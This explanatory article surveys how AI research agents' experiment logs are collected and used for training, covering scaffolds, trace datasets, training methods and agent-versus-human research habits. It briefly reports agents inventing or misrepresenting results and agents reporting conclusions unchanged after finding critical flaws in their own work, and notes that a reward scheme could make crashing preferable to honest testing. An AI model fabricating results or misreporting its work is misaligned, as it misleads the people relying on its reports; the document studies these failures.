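# Training AI research agents on logs of their own experiments

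## What does an AI research agent record, and why would anyone train on it?

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan, code, run and revise machine learning experiments over many steps. The software around the model, called its scaffold, gives it tools and a memory, and in some systems also decides which earlier attempt to extend next. Every run leaves a log, or trajectory, that records in order the model's reasoning, its actions and code, and the resulting output, including error messages and scores.

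Developers run thousands of these agents, mostly to test them, and accumulate many logs. Language models learn from text, and a log is text about research in progress, so several groups have tried training new agents on old logs. It is not obvious that this should work, since most experiments in a typical log fail.

### The loop, and three places where agents run it

Nearly all research agents follow the same loop. The agent reads the task, proposes a change, writes the code, runs it, reads the score and revises. The loop can be mechanical, as it is in AIDE, a scaffold for data science competitions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDE as a search through a tree of Python scripts. The model first drafts a few independent solutions. The scaffold then repeatedly picks the script with the best score so far and prompts the model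 to make one measurable change to it. When a script crashes, the scaffold gives the model the error message and prompts it for a repair. Because a fixed rule determines which script to improve next, an AIDE log contains no reasoning about that choice for another model to learn from.

The usual test for such agents is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets the description, the data and at most 24 hours. Kaggle often keeps the test answers private, so in those cases the benchmark's builders made a new test set from part of the public training data. During the run, the agent can check with a local server whether its submission file has a valid format, but the server gives no score, so the agent has to rely on scores it computes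 itself on data it has set aside. After the run, the grader computes a held-out score, meaning a score on data the agent could not see or tune against, and compares it with the human leaderboard to award a bronze, silver or gold medal. The best system of 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. By February 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* leaderboard had reached 61.3%, excluding entries whose submitters acknowledged using leaked test answers.

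*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is smaller and was designed with training in mind from the start. It offers 13 open-ended tasks in areas such as computer vision, language and game theory. A "gym" is an environment in which a learning program can act repeatedly and collect rewards, and this was the first one for machine learning tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes the format of a run. The agent starts from working baseline code. In each round it sees file contents, earlier tool outputs and feedback from the evaluator, writes some reasoning, and then takes one action, which can be inspecting or editing a file, running a command, or submitting a solution. It may submit several times, and its best submission counts.

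The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, carries research through to a finished paper. The first preprint about it, *The AI Scientist* (2024), put the cost at about $15 a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which works in four phases. It generates ideas and discards those too close to existing work, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript, and reviews it with an automated reviewer. The team submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold.

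### What is in a log

The AI Scientist keeps unusually well-organized records, with its experiments arranged in a tree. Each node holds a plan, the script, any error trace, the running time, the performance metrics, another model's critique of the code, the figures with feedback on them, and a final status of "buggy" or "non-buggy". Other systems keep a plain transcript, or a folder of code with its version history.

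Logs have also grown long. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, turned 1,000 research papers into runnable tasks and recorded agents' attempts at them. An average attempt took 5.4 hours and contained 25 experiments, with six revisions of the method and between three and four of the idea. But a long log can contain many scores and very few decisions made in response to them. In the 12-hour runs that *Automating ML for Science* (2026) analysed, Claude Opus averaged 490 turns and 338 tool calls, and it inspected each round of results before launching the next. OpenAI's Codex committed to one long script within the first hour, used it to run a sweep of more than a hundred experiments, and analysed nothing while the script ran.

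Many logs also contain few examples of an agent revising its research idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that in The AI Scientist, AIDE and several similar systems, results change the code or the plan while the research idea, or at least the question, stays fixed. Such logs are good evidence of how to get an idea working but contain little about when to give it up for a better one, which is a large part of what a human supervisor teaches. The attempts in *Scientist World* do include revised ideas, so the omission comes from how people build scaffolds and is not inherent to agents.

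### Why anyone wants them

Researchers leave most of this material out of their papers. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call the loss a "Storytelling Tax". To tell a straight story, researchers omit the failed experiments, the rejected hypotheses and the branching path that led to the final method, and other groups then repeat the same failures. To estimate the cost of failure, the paper uses 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. How much of that a later agent would save by training on the failures is harder to estimate.

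Cai and colleagues note that code repositories, like papers, preserve the final outcome without the debugging and step-by-step reasoning, and that collecting records of this process from people by hand is prohibitively expensive. Some human records do exist. *TraceML* (2026), for example, reconstructs successive versions of competitors' code from public Kaggle notebook histories, but version histories usually don't include the reasons for the changes.

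An agent leaves its record at no extra effort, because writing is how it acts. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), about a system that ran studies with human participants, draws the contrast plainly: the system left a complete paper trail of its decisions, while the choices of human scientists are typically opaque. (A reason in a log is still only what the model wrote at the time, and it may not be what drove the choice.)

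### Twelve experiments on leaves

To compare the training methods more easily, suppose an agent has to name the species of a leaf from a photograph. The baseline code gets 80% right on a validation set, the photographs the agent holds back to check its work. The agent then runs twelve experiments and logs them.

| No. | Change | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger network | none | Crash: out of memory |
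| 2 | Larger network, smaller batches | 77% | Worse |
| 3 | Learning rate ten times higher | 62% | Worse |
| 4 | Heavier distortion of the training images | 78% | Worse |
| 5 | Twice as much training | 80% | No change |
| 6 | Extra weight on rare species | 79% | Worse |
| 7 | Duplicate photographs removed | 80% | No change |
| 8 | Network pretrained on other images | none | Crash: images the wrong size |
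| 9 | As 8, images resized | none | Crash: wrong number of species in the output |
| 10 | As 9, output layer replaced | 74% | Worse |
| 11 | As 10, learning rate ten times lower | 86% | Better |
| 12 | Average of 11 and the network from 2 | none | Crash: out of time |

Four experiments crash, five score worse than the baseline, two make no difference and one improves on it. A dead end is a line of experiments that ends without improving the result. Experiments 1 to 7 and experiment 12 belong to dead ends. Experiments 8, 9 and 10 also fail, but they don't count as dead ends because the agent needs them to reach experiment 11, which improves the result.

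### What each training method takes from the log

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the text and actions in chosen examples. Write o_t for what the model sees at step t, h_t for its reasoning and a_t for its action. Training then makes this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ_t log π(h_t, a_t | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

π is the probability that the model assigns to the reasoning and action in the log, given everything up to that point. The observations appear only to the right of the bar, so the model learns to respond to error messages rather than write them. This is useful for experiments 8 to 11, which together give a short example of repair. But the formula doesn't weight anything by score, so SFT on the whole log trains the model to raise the learning rate tenfold (experiment 3) as strongly as it trains the model to make the fix in experiment 11.

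Training on a log will also teach the model any false statements in it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five instances in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent caught all five before the final draft, but a raw log would still contain them. In *Scientist World*, Lu and colleagues removed fabricated results from their training examples for this reason.

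Rejection sampling filters the data before SFT by generating many runs and keeping only those that pass a test. The result depends heavily on whether the test applies to whole runs or single experiments. Filtering whole runs keeps the entire leaf log, including all eight experiments on dead ends, because its best score beats the baseline. Filtering single experiments keeps only experiment 11 and discards the repairs that made it possible. Cai and colleagues filter whole runs. One of their filters keeps any run that beats the baseline. Another compares a run with other runs on the same task using z = (s − μ)/σ, where s is the run's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the task. If the other runs average 82% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the leaf run has z = 2 and the filter keeps it. They also drop logs of 32,768 tokens or more so that each remaining log fits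 in the model's context window, which probably removes some of the longest attempts to fix bugs.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes actions more or less likely according to the reward they earned, so it can learn from bad results as well as good ones. GRPO, a common version, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. In a group that averages 82%, the leaf run is 4 points above the mean, and a simple run-level reward would make everything the agent did in it more likely, including experiment 3. Rewarding each experiment separately avoids that, but someone must then choose a reward for experiment 1, which crashed and has no score. If a crash gets zero and experiment 2 gets −3 for the points it lost, the agent is better off crashing than fairly testing an idea that turns out slightly worse. RL also usually has the model make new attempts as it trains. A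 stored log contains actions that an older or different model took, so training on it requires limits on how far each update can move the model.

The last method trains an outcome predictor, a model that forecasts an experiment's result without running it. The leaf log provides twelve training examples, each pairing a proposed change with its result, and here the eleven failures are as usable as the one success. A scaffold could then use the predictor to rank ideas before running any of them. But because most of the examples are failures, a model that always predicts "no improvement" would be right eleven times out of twelve and still be useless for choosing what to run.

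### Whose log is it?

These methods can be used whatever the log's source, but the meaning of the result depends on that source. Self-generated data are trajectories from the model being trained or an earlier version of it. Teacher data are trajectories from a stronger model, and training a weaker model on them is called distillation.

In experiment 11, a strong model may lower the learning rate because it already knows that pretrained networks tend to need this. A weaker model that copies the step does improve, but it learns from the stronger model and hardly at all from the experiment. If the weaker model had instead tried five learning rates of its own and used the scores to find the one that worked, the new information would have come from the experiment. Only this second case is bootstrapping, in which a model gets better at research through its own experiments, with no stronger model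 or human researcher supplying the skill.

Much of the work so far uses teacher data. Cai and colleagues collected runs by GPT-5 and trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on them. They also tried Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-5, but it was still larger than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models trained on its runs. In *Scientist World*, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with SFT on other models' trajectories, then with GRPO on 1,500 ideas that already had scores, so using RL does not by itself make the data self-generated. GPT-5 wrote the tasks and grading scripts in *ML-AutoResearch*, so even a model trained only on its own runs there would still depend indirectly on GPT-5.

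### Dead ends and doubtful scores

One difficulty in all attempts to train on these logs is the large share of dead ends. The leaf log contains a success, but on 195 of the 555 tasks in *ML-AutoResearch*, GPT-5 never beat the baseline in up to 256 tries. A filter that keeps only runs that beat the baseline would discard every run from those tasks, where there is presumably the most left to learn.

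The other is the outcome label, the score or judgement used to decide what to learn from a run. The 86% in experiment 11 is the best of eight scores that the agent computed on the same validation photographs (the other four experiments crashed), and the held-out score could well be lower. Toledo and colleagues found this sort of gap on a 22-task subset of MLE-bench, where choosing each run's final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Small differences are also unreliable. Experiment 6 lost one point in a single run, and a different random seed might have reversed the result.

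A whole paper has no accuracy score, so its label has to be a judgement. Lu and colleagues checked the AI Scientist's automated reviewer against real conference decisions. It reached 66% balanced accuracy on papers from 2025, where guessing gets about 50%. Human reviewers also reach 66%, so judgements from either are noisy labels to train on.

Even an exact score can measure the wrong thing. Nathani and colleagues found that the leading models of early 2025 usually beat MLGym's baselines by finding better hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), without new hypotheses or algorithms. Experiment 11 likewise gained six points from a standard recipe with a sensible setting, and a reward based on accuracy would be the same for a new method that gained six points.

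## How much of this data exists, and what is in it?

Research groups released three public collections of AI research logs in 2026. Scientist World, from Lu and colleagues at Princeton, contains attempts to improve on the methods of published AI papers. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) released CamylaTrace-232k, the logs of a system that designs neural networks to outline organs and tumours in medical images. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) recorded models working on short scientific questions.

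| | Scientist World | CamylaTrace-232k | OpenDiscoveryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,200 attempts | 62 projects | 558 trajectories |
| Typical length | 25 experiments over 5.4 hours | 22 trials | 2 steps |
| Subject | Machine learning methods | Medical image analysis | Drugs, materials, genomics, literature |
| Outcome label | Measured gain over a paper's method | Measured score against existing networks | Mostly another model's judgement |

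Lu and colleagues give a total of about 6,400 hours for Scientist World and an average of 5.4 hours per attempt, which suggests it contains about 1,200 attempts. At 25 experiments per attempt, the collection would hold roughly 30,000 experiments. The three collections together still contain fewer than 2,000 runs, while Cai and colleagues gathered about 34,000 GPT-5 trajectories for training.

### Scientist World

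Each task starts from a published paper. Builder agents first reproduce the paper's method on a smaller scale. Research agents then attempt the task in one of two modes. In "improve" mode they get the reproduced method and try to beat it. In "innovate" mode they get the problem and the data, but the folder for the method is empty.

After every turn, the system saves the agent's files with git, software that keeps each version of a project. An attempt leaves 35 saved versions on average, so a reader can recover code that the agent later deleted and match a score to the code that produced it. The 6,400 hours are elapsed time, including time agents spent waiting for jobs to finish.

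The logs cover the 1,000 tasks very unevenly. Sixteen models from seven developers each attempted the same ten low-compute tasks in both modes, which accounts for about 320 attempts. That leaves fewer than 900 attempts for the other 990 tasks, so some probably have no logs.

Lu and colleagues kept the attempts that made things worse, but these are a minority. In the benchmark runs, agents beat the paper's reproduced method in 84% of "improve" attempts and 74% of "innovate" attempts. Most of the failures in this collection are therefore likely to be experiments that the agent tried and dropped during attempts that ended well.

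The outcome label is a number called Frontier-Normalized Improvement (FNI):

FNI = 100 × Σ_c w_c δ_c / (σ_c b)

Here δ_c is the agent's gain over the paper's method on metric c, and w_c is the metric's weight. σ_c is the standard deviation of the gains that a fixed group of reference models made on the same metric. b is the average absolute value of the reference models' scores, and dividing by it makes a typical score 100. Suppose a task has one metric, accuracy, and the reference models' gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent that gains 3 points gets 3/2 = 1.5 before dividing by b. If b is 1.2, the agent's FNI is 100 × 1.5/1.2 = 125.

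A score of zero means the agent matched the paper's result. Because the formula compares the agent with other models, a score of 125 can mean a gain of many points on one task and a fraction of a point on another. This makes the score a poor label for finding important discoveries, though it works well for ranking attempts at the same task.

Half of the label comes from held-out data, and the system locks the agent's method before testing it on that data. In 8% of "improve" runs and 5% of "innovate" runs, the method improved results on the visible data but worsened them on the held-out data.

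### CamylaTrace-232k

Camyla ran twice on each of 31 medical image datasets, with only the model that proposed research ideas changing between runs (DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each project could test up to three proposals, with about ten trials for each. In every trial, two coding agents separately wrote the next version of the network, and the system kept the one with the better score.

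The "232k" refers to 232,499 events from 2,865 coding sessions. An event is a prompt, a message, an action or the result of a tool call. Of the 62 projects, 40 succeeded.

Success depends mainly on the Dice score, which measures how well the region that a network marks (A) overlaps with the correct region (B):

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A perfect match scores 100%. A project succeeds if its best network beats the strongest of 14 existing designs by more than 0.5 percentage points, or if the two are within 0.5 points of each other and the new network draws more accurate boundaries. Thirteen of the 40 successes came from this boundary rule, and in several of them the new network's Dice score was slightly lower than the existing design's. Camyla seems to choose its best trial using the same images that decide success. If so, the success labels are not based on held-out images.

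### Sixty trials on intestinal MRI

One dataset required the system to mark ten structures in MRI scans of the abdomen. The best existing network, U-Mamba, scored 71.79%. In both runs, Camyla used its full budget of three proposals with ten trials each, and none of the 60 trials succeeded.

Gao and colleagues trace one of these proposals trial by trial. It estimates an "anatomical flow field" across the scan and spreads image features along it. In trials 1 to 5, the agents compared local and global ways of controlling the flow. Trial 6 refined an earlier version. Trial 7 added several components that voted on the result and repeated the spreading step, trial 8 cut memory use, and trial 10 again refined an earlier version. The best score, 67.58%, came from trial 1. The agents kept the flow field in all nine later trials, and none of them improved on that score.

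The other proposals used different ideas and also failed. The best trial scored about 1.4 points below U-Mamba. One trial in the Claude run drew slightly better boundaries than U-Mamba, but its Dice score was 2.2 points lower, so it counted as a failure.

Changing direction sooner may not have helped the agents. Three conventional programs for automatically designing such networks also scored below U-Mamba on these scans, so there may have been no easy improvement to find. A label of "failed" can mean that the agent searched badly or that the task had little room for improvement, and a model trained on these logs should learn different lessons from the two.

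### Six failures and a change of design

The bone tumour project, which involved marking tumours in X-rays, began much further behind. The best existing network scored 44.45%, while Camyla's first six trials in the DeepSeek run scored between 18.6% and 26.4%. All six used nested layers of cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one set of image features draw on another.

In trial 7 the system replaced that design with axial attention, which relates parts of the image along one direction at a time, and the score rose to 47.11%. Trial 8 reached 50.17% by processing the image at several scales. Trials 9 and 10 tidied the code and reduced memory use, but neither scored higher.

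Gao and colleagues credit the change to Camyla's feedback system. After a failed trial, a separate diagnostic agent writes five suggestions of different kinds, such as a new architecture, a different setting or a bug fix, and each coding agent picks one or two. In a small test on five datasets, replacing the five suggestions with a single recommended fix reduced the number of datasets on which Camyla succeeded from four to three, and delayed its first success from trial 4.8 to trial 7.3 on average. The feedback system can't be the whole explanation, because it was also running during the intestinal MRI project, where the agents stayed with the flow field for all ten trials.

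The size of the failures may also have mattered. Camyla rates a trial with score m against a baseline score m₀ as (m − m₀)/m₀ when the trial falls below the baseline, and uses the ratings to divide effort among proposals. The best flow-field trial is rated −0.06, and the best of the six failed bone tumour trials is rated −0.41. An agent has much more reason to keep adjusting a design that is 6% below the baseline than one that is 41% below.

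Unlike many agent logs, the bone tumour log includes a change of idea in response to results. A filter that keeps successful projects would keep this whole log, including the six poor trials that explain why the change made sense, but would discard all 60 intestinal MRI trials.

### OpenDiscoveryTrace

Bansal and Balaji's collection is less relevant to machine learning research than its name suggests. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 372 of the 558 trajectories by each working through the same 124 tasks. The tasks range in difficulty from finding the molecular weight of aspirin to proposing a new hypothesis about using an existing drug against Alzheimer's disease. The agents can run short Python programs, but they don't train models for hours and revise them. Another 120 entries are single responses from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

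The format of this data is more useful than its content. Each step has nine fields, including the model's thought, its action, what it observed, any error, its stated confidence and what prompted any change of strategy. That last field would be valuable in longer research logs, where someone otherwise has to find changes of strategy by reading. But the median trajectory from the three leading models here has only two steps, and only about a third of their trajectories contain a revision.

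Other models judged 363 of the trajectories and marked 87% as successful, which leaves fewer than 50 failures to learn from. The labels also barely reflect how many errors the agents made. Claude averaged 2.5 per trajectory and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08, yet their success rates were 84% and 89%. A fine-tuning set of only successful runs would still contain many of Claude's mistaken tool calls.

Bansal and Balaji also tested whether simple statistics about a trajectory, such as its number of steps and errors, could predict success. None of their five statistical models did better than always guessing the more common outcome. They did not give these models the text of the agents' reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about what a language model could learn from the full logs.

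### What the archives leave out

A collection can list hundreds of thousands of events and still omit much of the text that a model would need for training. The sample event that Gao and colleagues publish from CamylaTrace-232k contains the opening words of a message, "I will modify the encoder...", and the message's length, 27,750, presumably in characters. If the other events follow this format, the archive records what kind of step the agent took but not the full prompt or response, which supervised fine-tuning needs.

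Much of the discarded code seems to be missing too. Camyla produced more than 2,700 network implementations, but the archive has 1,343 code files. Two agents competed in every trial, so the archive most likely holds only the winner's code. That would remove many of the most useful comparisons, in which two agents start from the same code and feedback and one does much better.

CamylaTrace-232k also covers only the experiments. It leaves out the earlier stage, in which agents searched the literature and chose their proposals, so a model trained on it would get the proposals without the research that led to them. It leaves out the later stage too, in which agents tested which parts of a successful network mattered.

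OpenDiscoveryTrace cuts off the raw response at each step after 3,000 characters. Most of its web searches are simulated. The three leading models produced search results from memory, except in 60 additional trajectories that used live databases. An agent trained on the simulated searches could learn to treat its own recollections as evidence.

### Failures that agents record on purpose

Some agents record their failures for their own use. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system in which teams of agents share results without a central planner. Each team keeps a dead-end registry, where each entry records a direction the team tested, why the team rejected it and how much performance changed. The agents use the registry to avoid repeating failed experiments, and other teams can read it. A separate shared log lists every completed experiment with its result. If a team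 runs about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen their discussion and may regroup around other ideas.

For the leaf classifier, an entry might read: "heavier distortion of the training images; down 2 points; distortion hides the leaf edges." This is much shorter than a raw log and already has a label, so it would suit an outcome predictor. However, the agent measured only the change in score. The reason is its interpretation, which it may never have tested.

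A good idea can also end up in the registry because of random variation, as might have happened with experiment 6 on the leaves. AutoScientists repeats a small improvement with a second random seed before accepting it, and a small drop in performance would need the same check.

A bad implementation is a more serious source of error. In another Camyla project, on images of the eye, the proposal was to divide each image into pieces according to its local complexity. The coding agent used a fixed grid instead and scored 60.95%, against a baseline of 71.42%. A registry entry saying that adaptive division costs ten points would have been false, because the agent had not tried it. Camyla's diagnostic agent compared the code with the proposal and found the substitution. Three trials later, a version that did estimate complexity scored 79.88%, and the next one reached 81.91%. (The evaluation used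 only eight images, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

Camyla's summaries separate bugs from ideas that did not work. That distinction would be worth adding to any log meant for training, since it can't be inferred from the score alone.

### What the data costs

OpenDiscoveryTrace cost about $340, or roughly 60 cents per trajectory. Logs of real machine learning experiments cost far more, because the agents have to train the models they propose.

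The 62 Camyla projects used 5,461.9 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Gao, Li and colleagues also paid an average of $23 to $26 per dataset in each run for the language models, or about $1,500 in total. The unsuccessful projects averaged 130.3 GPU-hours and the successful ones 64.9, mainly because the accounting for a project stops once a proposal has beaten the baseline. Filtering out the 22 failures before training would therefore discard data that took just over half of the computing time to produce.

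Compute use varies a great deal between projects. The intestinal MRI dead end used about 115 GPU-hours over the two runs, while the bone tumour projects, which count as successes, used about 490.

In Scientist World, each attempt could use up to 30 GPU-hours and 200 turns. The 1,200 or so attempts therefore used at most about 36,000 GPU-hours, and probably far fewer, because the benchmark tasks were among those that needed less compute. Building the 1,000 tasks took another 2,286 GPU-hours, along with 51 billion input tokens and 231 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Input exceeds output by about 220 to 1, presumably because an agent rereads files and earlier messages at every turn.

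### Permission to train on it

OpenDiscoveryTrace has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse the data if they credit its creators. But the licence covers only the rights that Bansal and Balaji can grant. Much of the text came from commercial models, and the licence does not override the terms of use set by the companies that run them, which may forbid training competing models on their output.

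Bansal and Balaji plan to publish full traces where the companies' terms permit it. Elsewhere, they plan to provide summaries that list the phases of work, the tool calls and the errors without the model's own words. They estimate that the summaries keep more than 90% of the value for analysis. The summaries would lose much more of their value for fine-tuning, because the missing words are what the new model would learn to produce.

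A developer's terms may allow logs to be published but still restrict training on them, so a group that wants to train on these logs has to check both. For Scientist World, that means checking the terms of seven developers. A more cautious group could use only the attempts by open-weight models such as GLM 5.2, whose licences may be less restrictive, but it would lose the logs of the strongest agents.

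## How do agents' dead ends differ from those of human researchers?

A failed experiment is useful training data if the log shows someone learning from it. In the leaf example, the agent got 74% in experiment 10 and responded by lowering the learning rate, which is a sensible step for another model to copy. If it had instead tried ten more small variations on experiment 3, a model trained on the log would have learned to do that. Camyla's logs contain both patterns, so it's unclear from them which is typical.

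*TraceML* compares agents with people working on the same problems. It holds 4,465 human trajectories from 134 Kaggle competitions. Each trajectory is a series of saved versions of someone's code, with the available scores. The comparison covers seven of the competitions, with 430 human trajectories and 207 from agents. Language models labelled what each version contained and what each edit changed.

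The agents used two scaffolds, Codex and MLEvolve, both running gpt-5.4-mini, a small model. Codex edits one folder of code in a single loop. MLEvolve grows a tree of candidate solutions, and *TraceML* treats each path from the root to a leaf as a separate trajectory. The comparisons below use only ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches, each lasting twelve hours.

| | Humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
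|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that change direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Eligible versions that return to an earlier approach | 9.1% (top humans) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Setbacks after which the score recovered | 79.4% (top humans) | 89.0% | 41.1% |

### Changing direction

*TraceML* counts an edit as a pivot, or change of direction, if it changes the backbone (the main network), the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation scheme. In the leaf log, switching to a pretrained network in experiment 8 is a pivot, but raising the learning rate in experiment 3 is not.

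Codex rarely changed its approach. It spent much of its effort on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, and 78% of its ensemble edits only reweighted models it already had. When humans added or replaced a model, their next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve, and when they only changed the weights, it was 5.8 points less likely to improve. Neither kind of edit made a difference for Codex.

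The 9% figure may overstate how often Codex pivots. Pooling all 1,695 edits from the ten runs gives a pivot rate of 2.8%, and the two runs with the highest rates had only seven and eight edits.

MLEvolve pivoted more than twice as often as humans but gained nothing from it. *TraceML* scores each of the three steps after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. Humans averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008. The human gain is small, but it suggests that people chose when to pivot based on their results, at least to some extent. If an agent changes direction regardless of its results, a model trained on its log will learn no more about when to change direction than it would from the log of an agent that never does.

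### Going back to abandoned work

People also return to approaches they had dropped. To detect this, *TraceML* compares the features of two code versions, A and B, using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two versions is the number of features they share divided by the number found in either. A version counts as a return if its similarity to some earlier, non-adjacent version is at least 0.6 and exceeds its similarity to the version just before it by at least 0.1. The run must also have moved away in between, to a similarity below 0.5. The test skips the first two versions of every trajectory and any trajectory with fewer than four versions.

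Suppose the leaf agent finds in experiment 11 that a lower learning rate gets the pretrained network to work, then tries that rate on the larger network from experiment 2, which had scored 77%. That would be a return in the everyday sense, and it would make the earlier failure useful.

Top-ranked humans returned to an earlier version on 531 of 5,838 eligible versions, and 78.5% of those returns beat the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions and MLEvolve never returned in 344. At the human rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve 31 times. The MLEvolve figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tree search can go back by growing a new branch from an old solution, and splitting the tree into separate paths would hide that.

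Codex recovered its score after a setback slightly more often than top humans did. But only 56.2% of its recoveries reached a new best score, compared with 95.9% for top humans. It usually got back to its earlier score by continuing to adjust the current solution.

### What a planning prompt repaired

Telling the agent what good competitors do might fix some of this. *TraceML* tested a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens on Codex, with a reminder every 30 minutes. The prompt told the agent to start with small changes, build an ensemble early and keep adding models to it. It also banned repeated tweaking and the use of a single validation split.

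Three of Codex's habits moved to roughly the human level. It re-weighted its ensembles about a fifth as often as before, gave more attention to ensembling overall, and began making small early edits. The ban on a single validation split overcorrected, because Codex stopped using one altogether, while top humans still used one in about a quarter of their versions.

Scores improved on five of the seven competitions, and the changes on the other two were within noise. The largest gains came where the starting scores were very poor. In one competition the score rose from 0.023 to 0.781, and in another from 0.545 to 0.877 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In those cases the prompt may have prevented a broken run more than it improved the agent's research.

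With the prompt, Codex switched between kinds of work, such as preparing data and training models, less often than before. It switched on 2.2% of steps, compared with about 7% in earlier runs and 13% to 14% for humans, even though the reminder included a question about whether it had been stuck on one kind of task.

### Writing down that an approach is exhausted

Kaggle code doesn't show whether an agent noticed that its approach had stopped working. Agents that keep written notes provide better evidence on this. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied agents that had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a benchmark. They defined a strategy as a combination of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Across 1,338 trajectories, only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs changed strategy, or 2.1%. (They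 could identify the data source in fewer than half of the relevant experiments, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.)

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.6 an experiment journal, a library of technical advice and a second agent to evaluate its results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an entry in the journal read "SFT plateau confirmed" when the trained model was solving 102 or 103 of them. The evaluator wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" and recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports. The main agent wrote the scripts for reinforcement learning but never ran them, and instead trained 14 variants with SFT.

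The evaluator ran on the same model as the main agent, so the model could make the diagnosis. Across three runs, one from each of three benchmarks, the main agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing it. Many of the 21 repeated the same advice.

To test whether the advice the agent had ignored was good, Lim and colleagues went back to the middle of three completed runs and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. The new branches beat the original continuations on all three benchmarks, including by 17.44 points on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and 10.8 points on HumanEval. When told only to reconsider its strategy, the agent kept SFT every time.

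These tests show that switching could help, but not that it mattered most. The researchers chose the alternatives after seeing the completed runs. The branches that switched reached 65.2% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval. Other runs with the same journal and tools but no instruction to switch averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval.

When writing up their conclusions, agents also often fail to act on problems they have identified. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined runs on 100 research tasks and found that in 82.5% of analyses the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work, then reported the conclusion unchanged.

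### Ideas dropped too early

Agents can also give up on an idea before they have tested it properly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both.

One question was how to detect when a model for tables of data has become unreliable on new data. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial tests. It had more than 100 hours left but spent them on a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. One reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

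The other question was about measuring and controlling a language model's personality traits. The agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some quick positive results with the first, then dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

The study names five recurring failures, all of which would be visible in the logs:

- poor judgement about what is good enough to publish
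- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- poor use of time and money
- drift away from instructions

The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The two agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents did respond to some evidence. In the personality project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim, so the agent reported a negative result. In response to evidence, the agents revised their claims much more readily than their overall approach. The study's design may have contributed to this, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed.

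Dropping an idea too early causes a different training problem than persisting too long, because the log records the idea as a failure when the agent has barely tested it or has tested something else. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe an agent that was meant to combine two methods for planning in a simulated world. With 1% of the training steps complete, it ran into time limits and replaced the design with a simpler standard method. The log therefore contains very little evidence about the original idea, regardless of how the simpler method scored.

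### Why the evidence doesn't change the plan

One explanation is that agents can read a result but struggle to work out what their competing hypotheses would have predicted. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial 20-gene networks, each with one hidden fault. Agents could raise, lower or block gene activity and observe the effects. They then had to name the fault and restore the network to health.

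In 91% of sessions where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a plausible alternative, agents ran at least one such experiment. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions, even though they typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the decisive evidence.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the full records of earlier sessions. When the record listed two possible faults and what each one predicted, the models chose the correct one in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they did so in only 51% to 74%.

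The leaf agent would face a similar problem after experiment 4, where heavier distortion of the images lowered accuracy. The distortion may have hidden the leaf edges, or the network may have needed longer training to cope with it. More training would help substantially only in the second case. An agent that doesn't work out what each explanation implies has little reason to prefer one next experiment over another.

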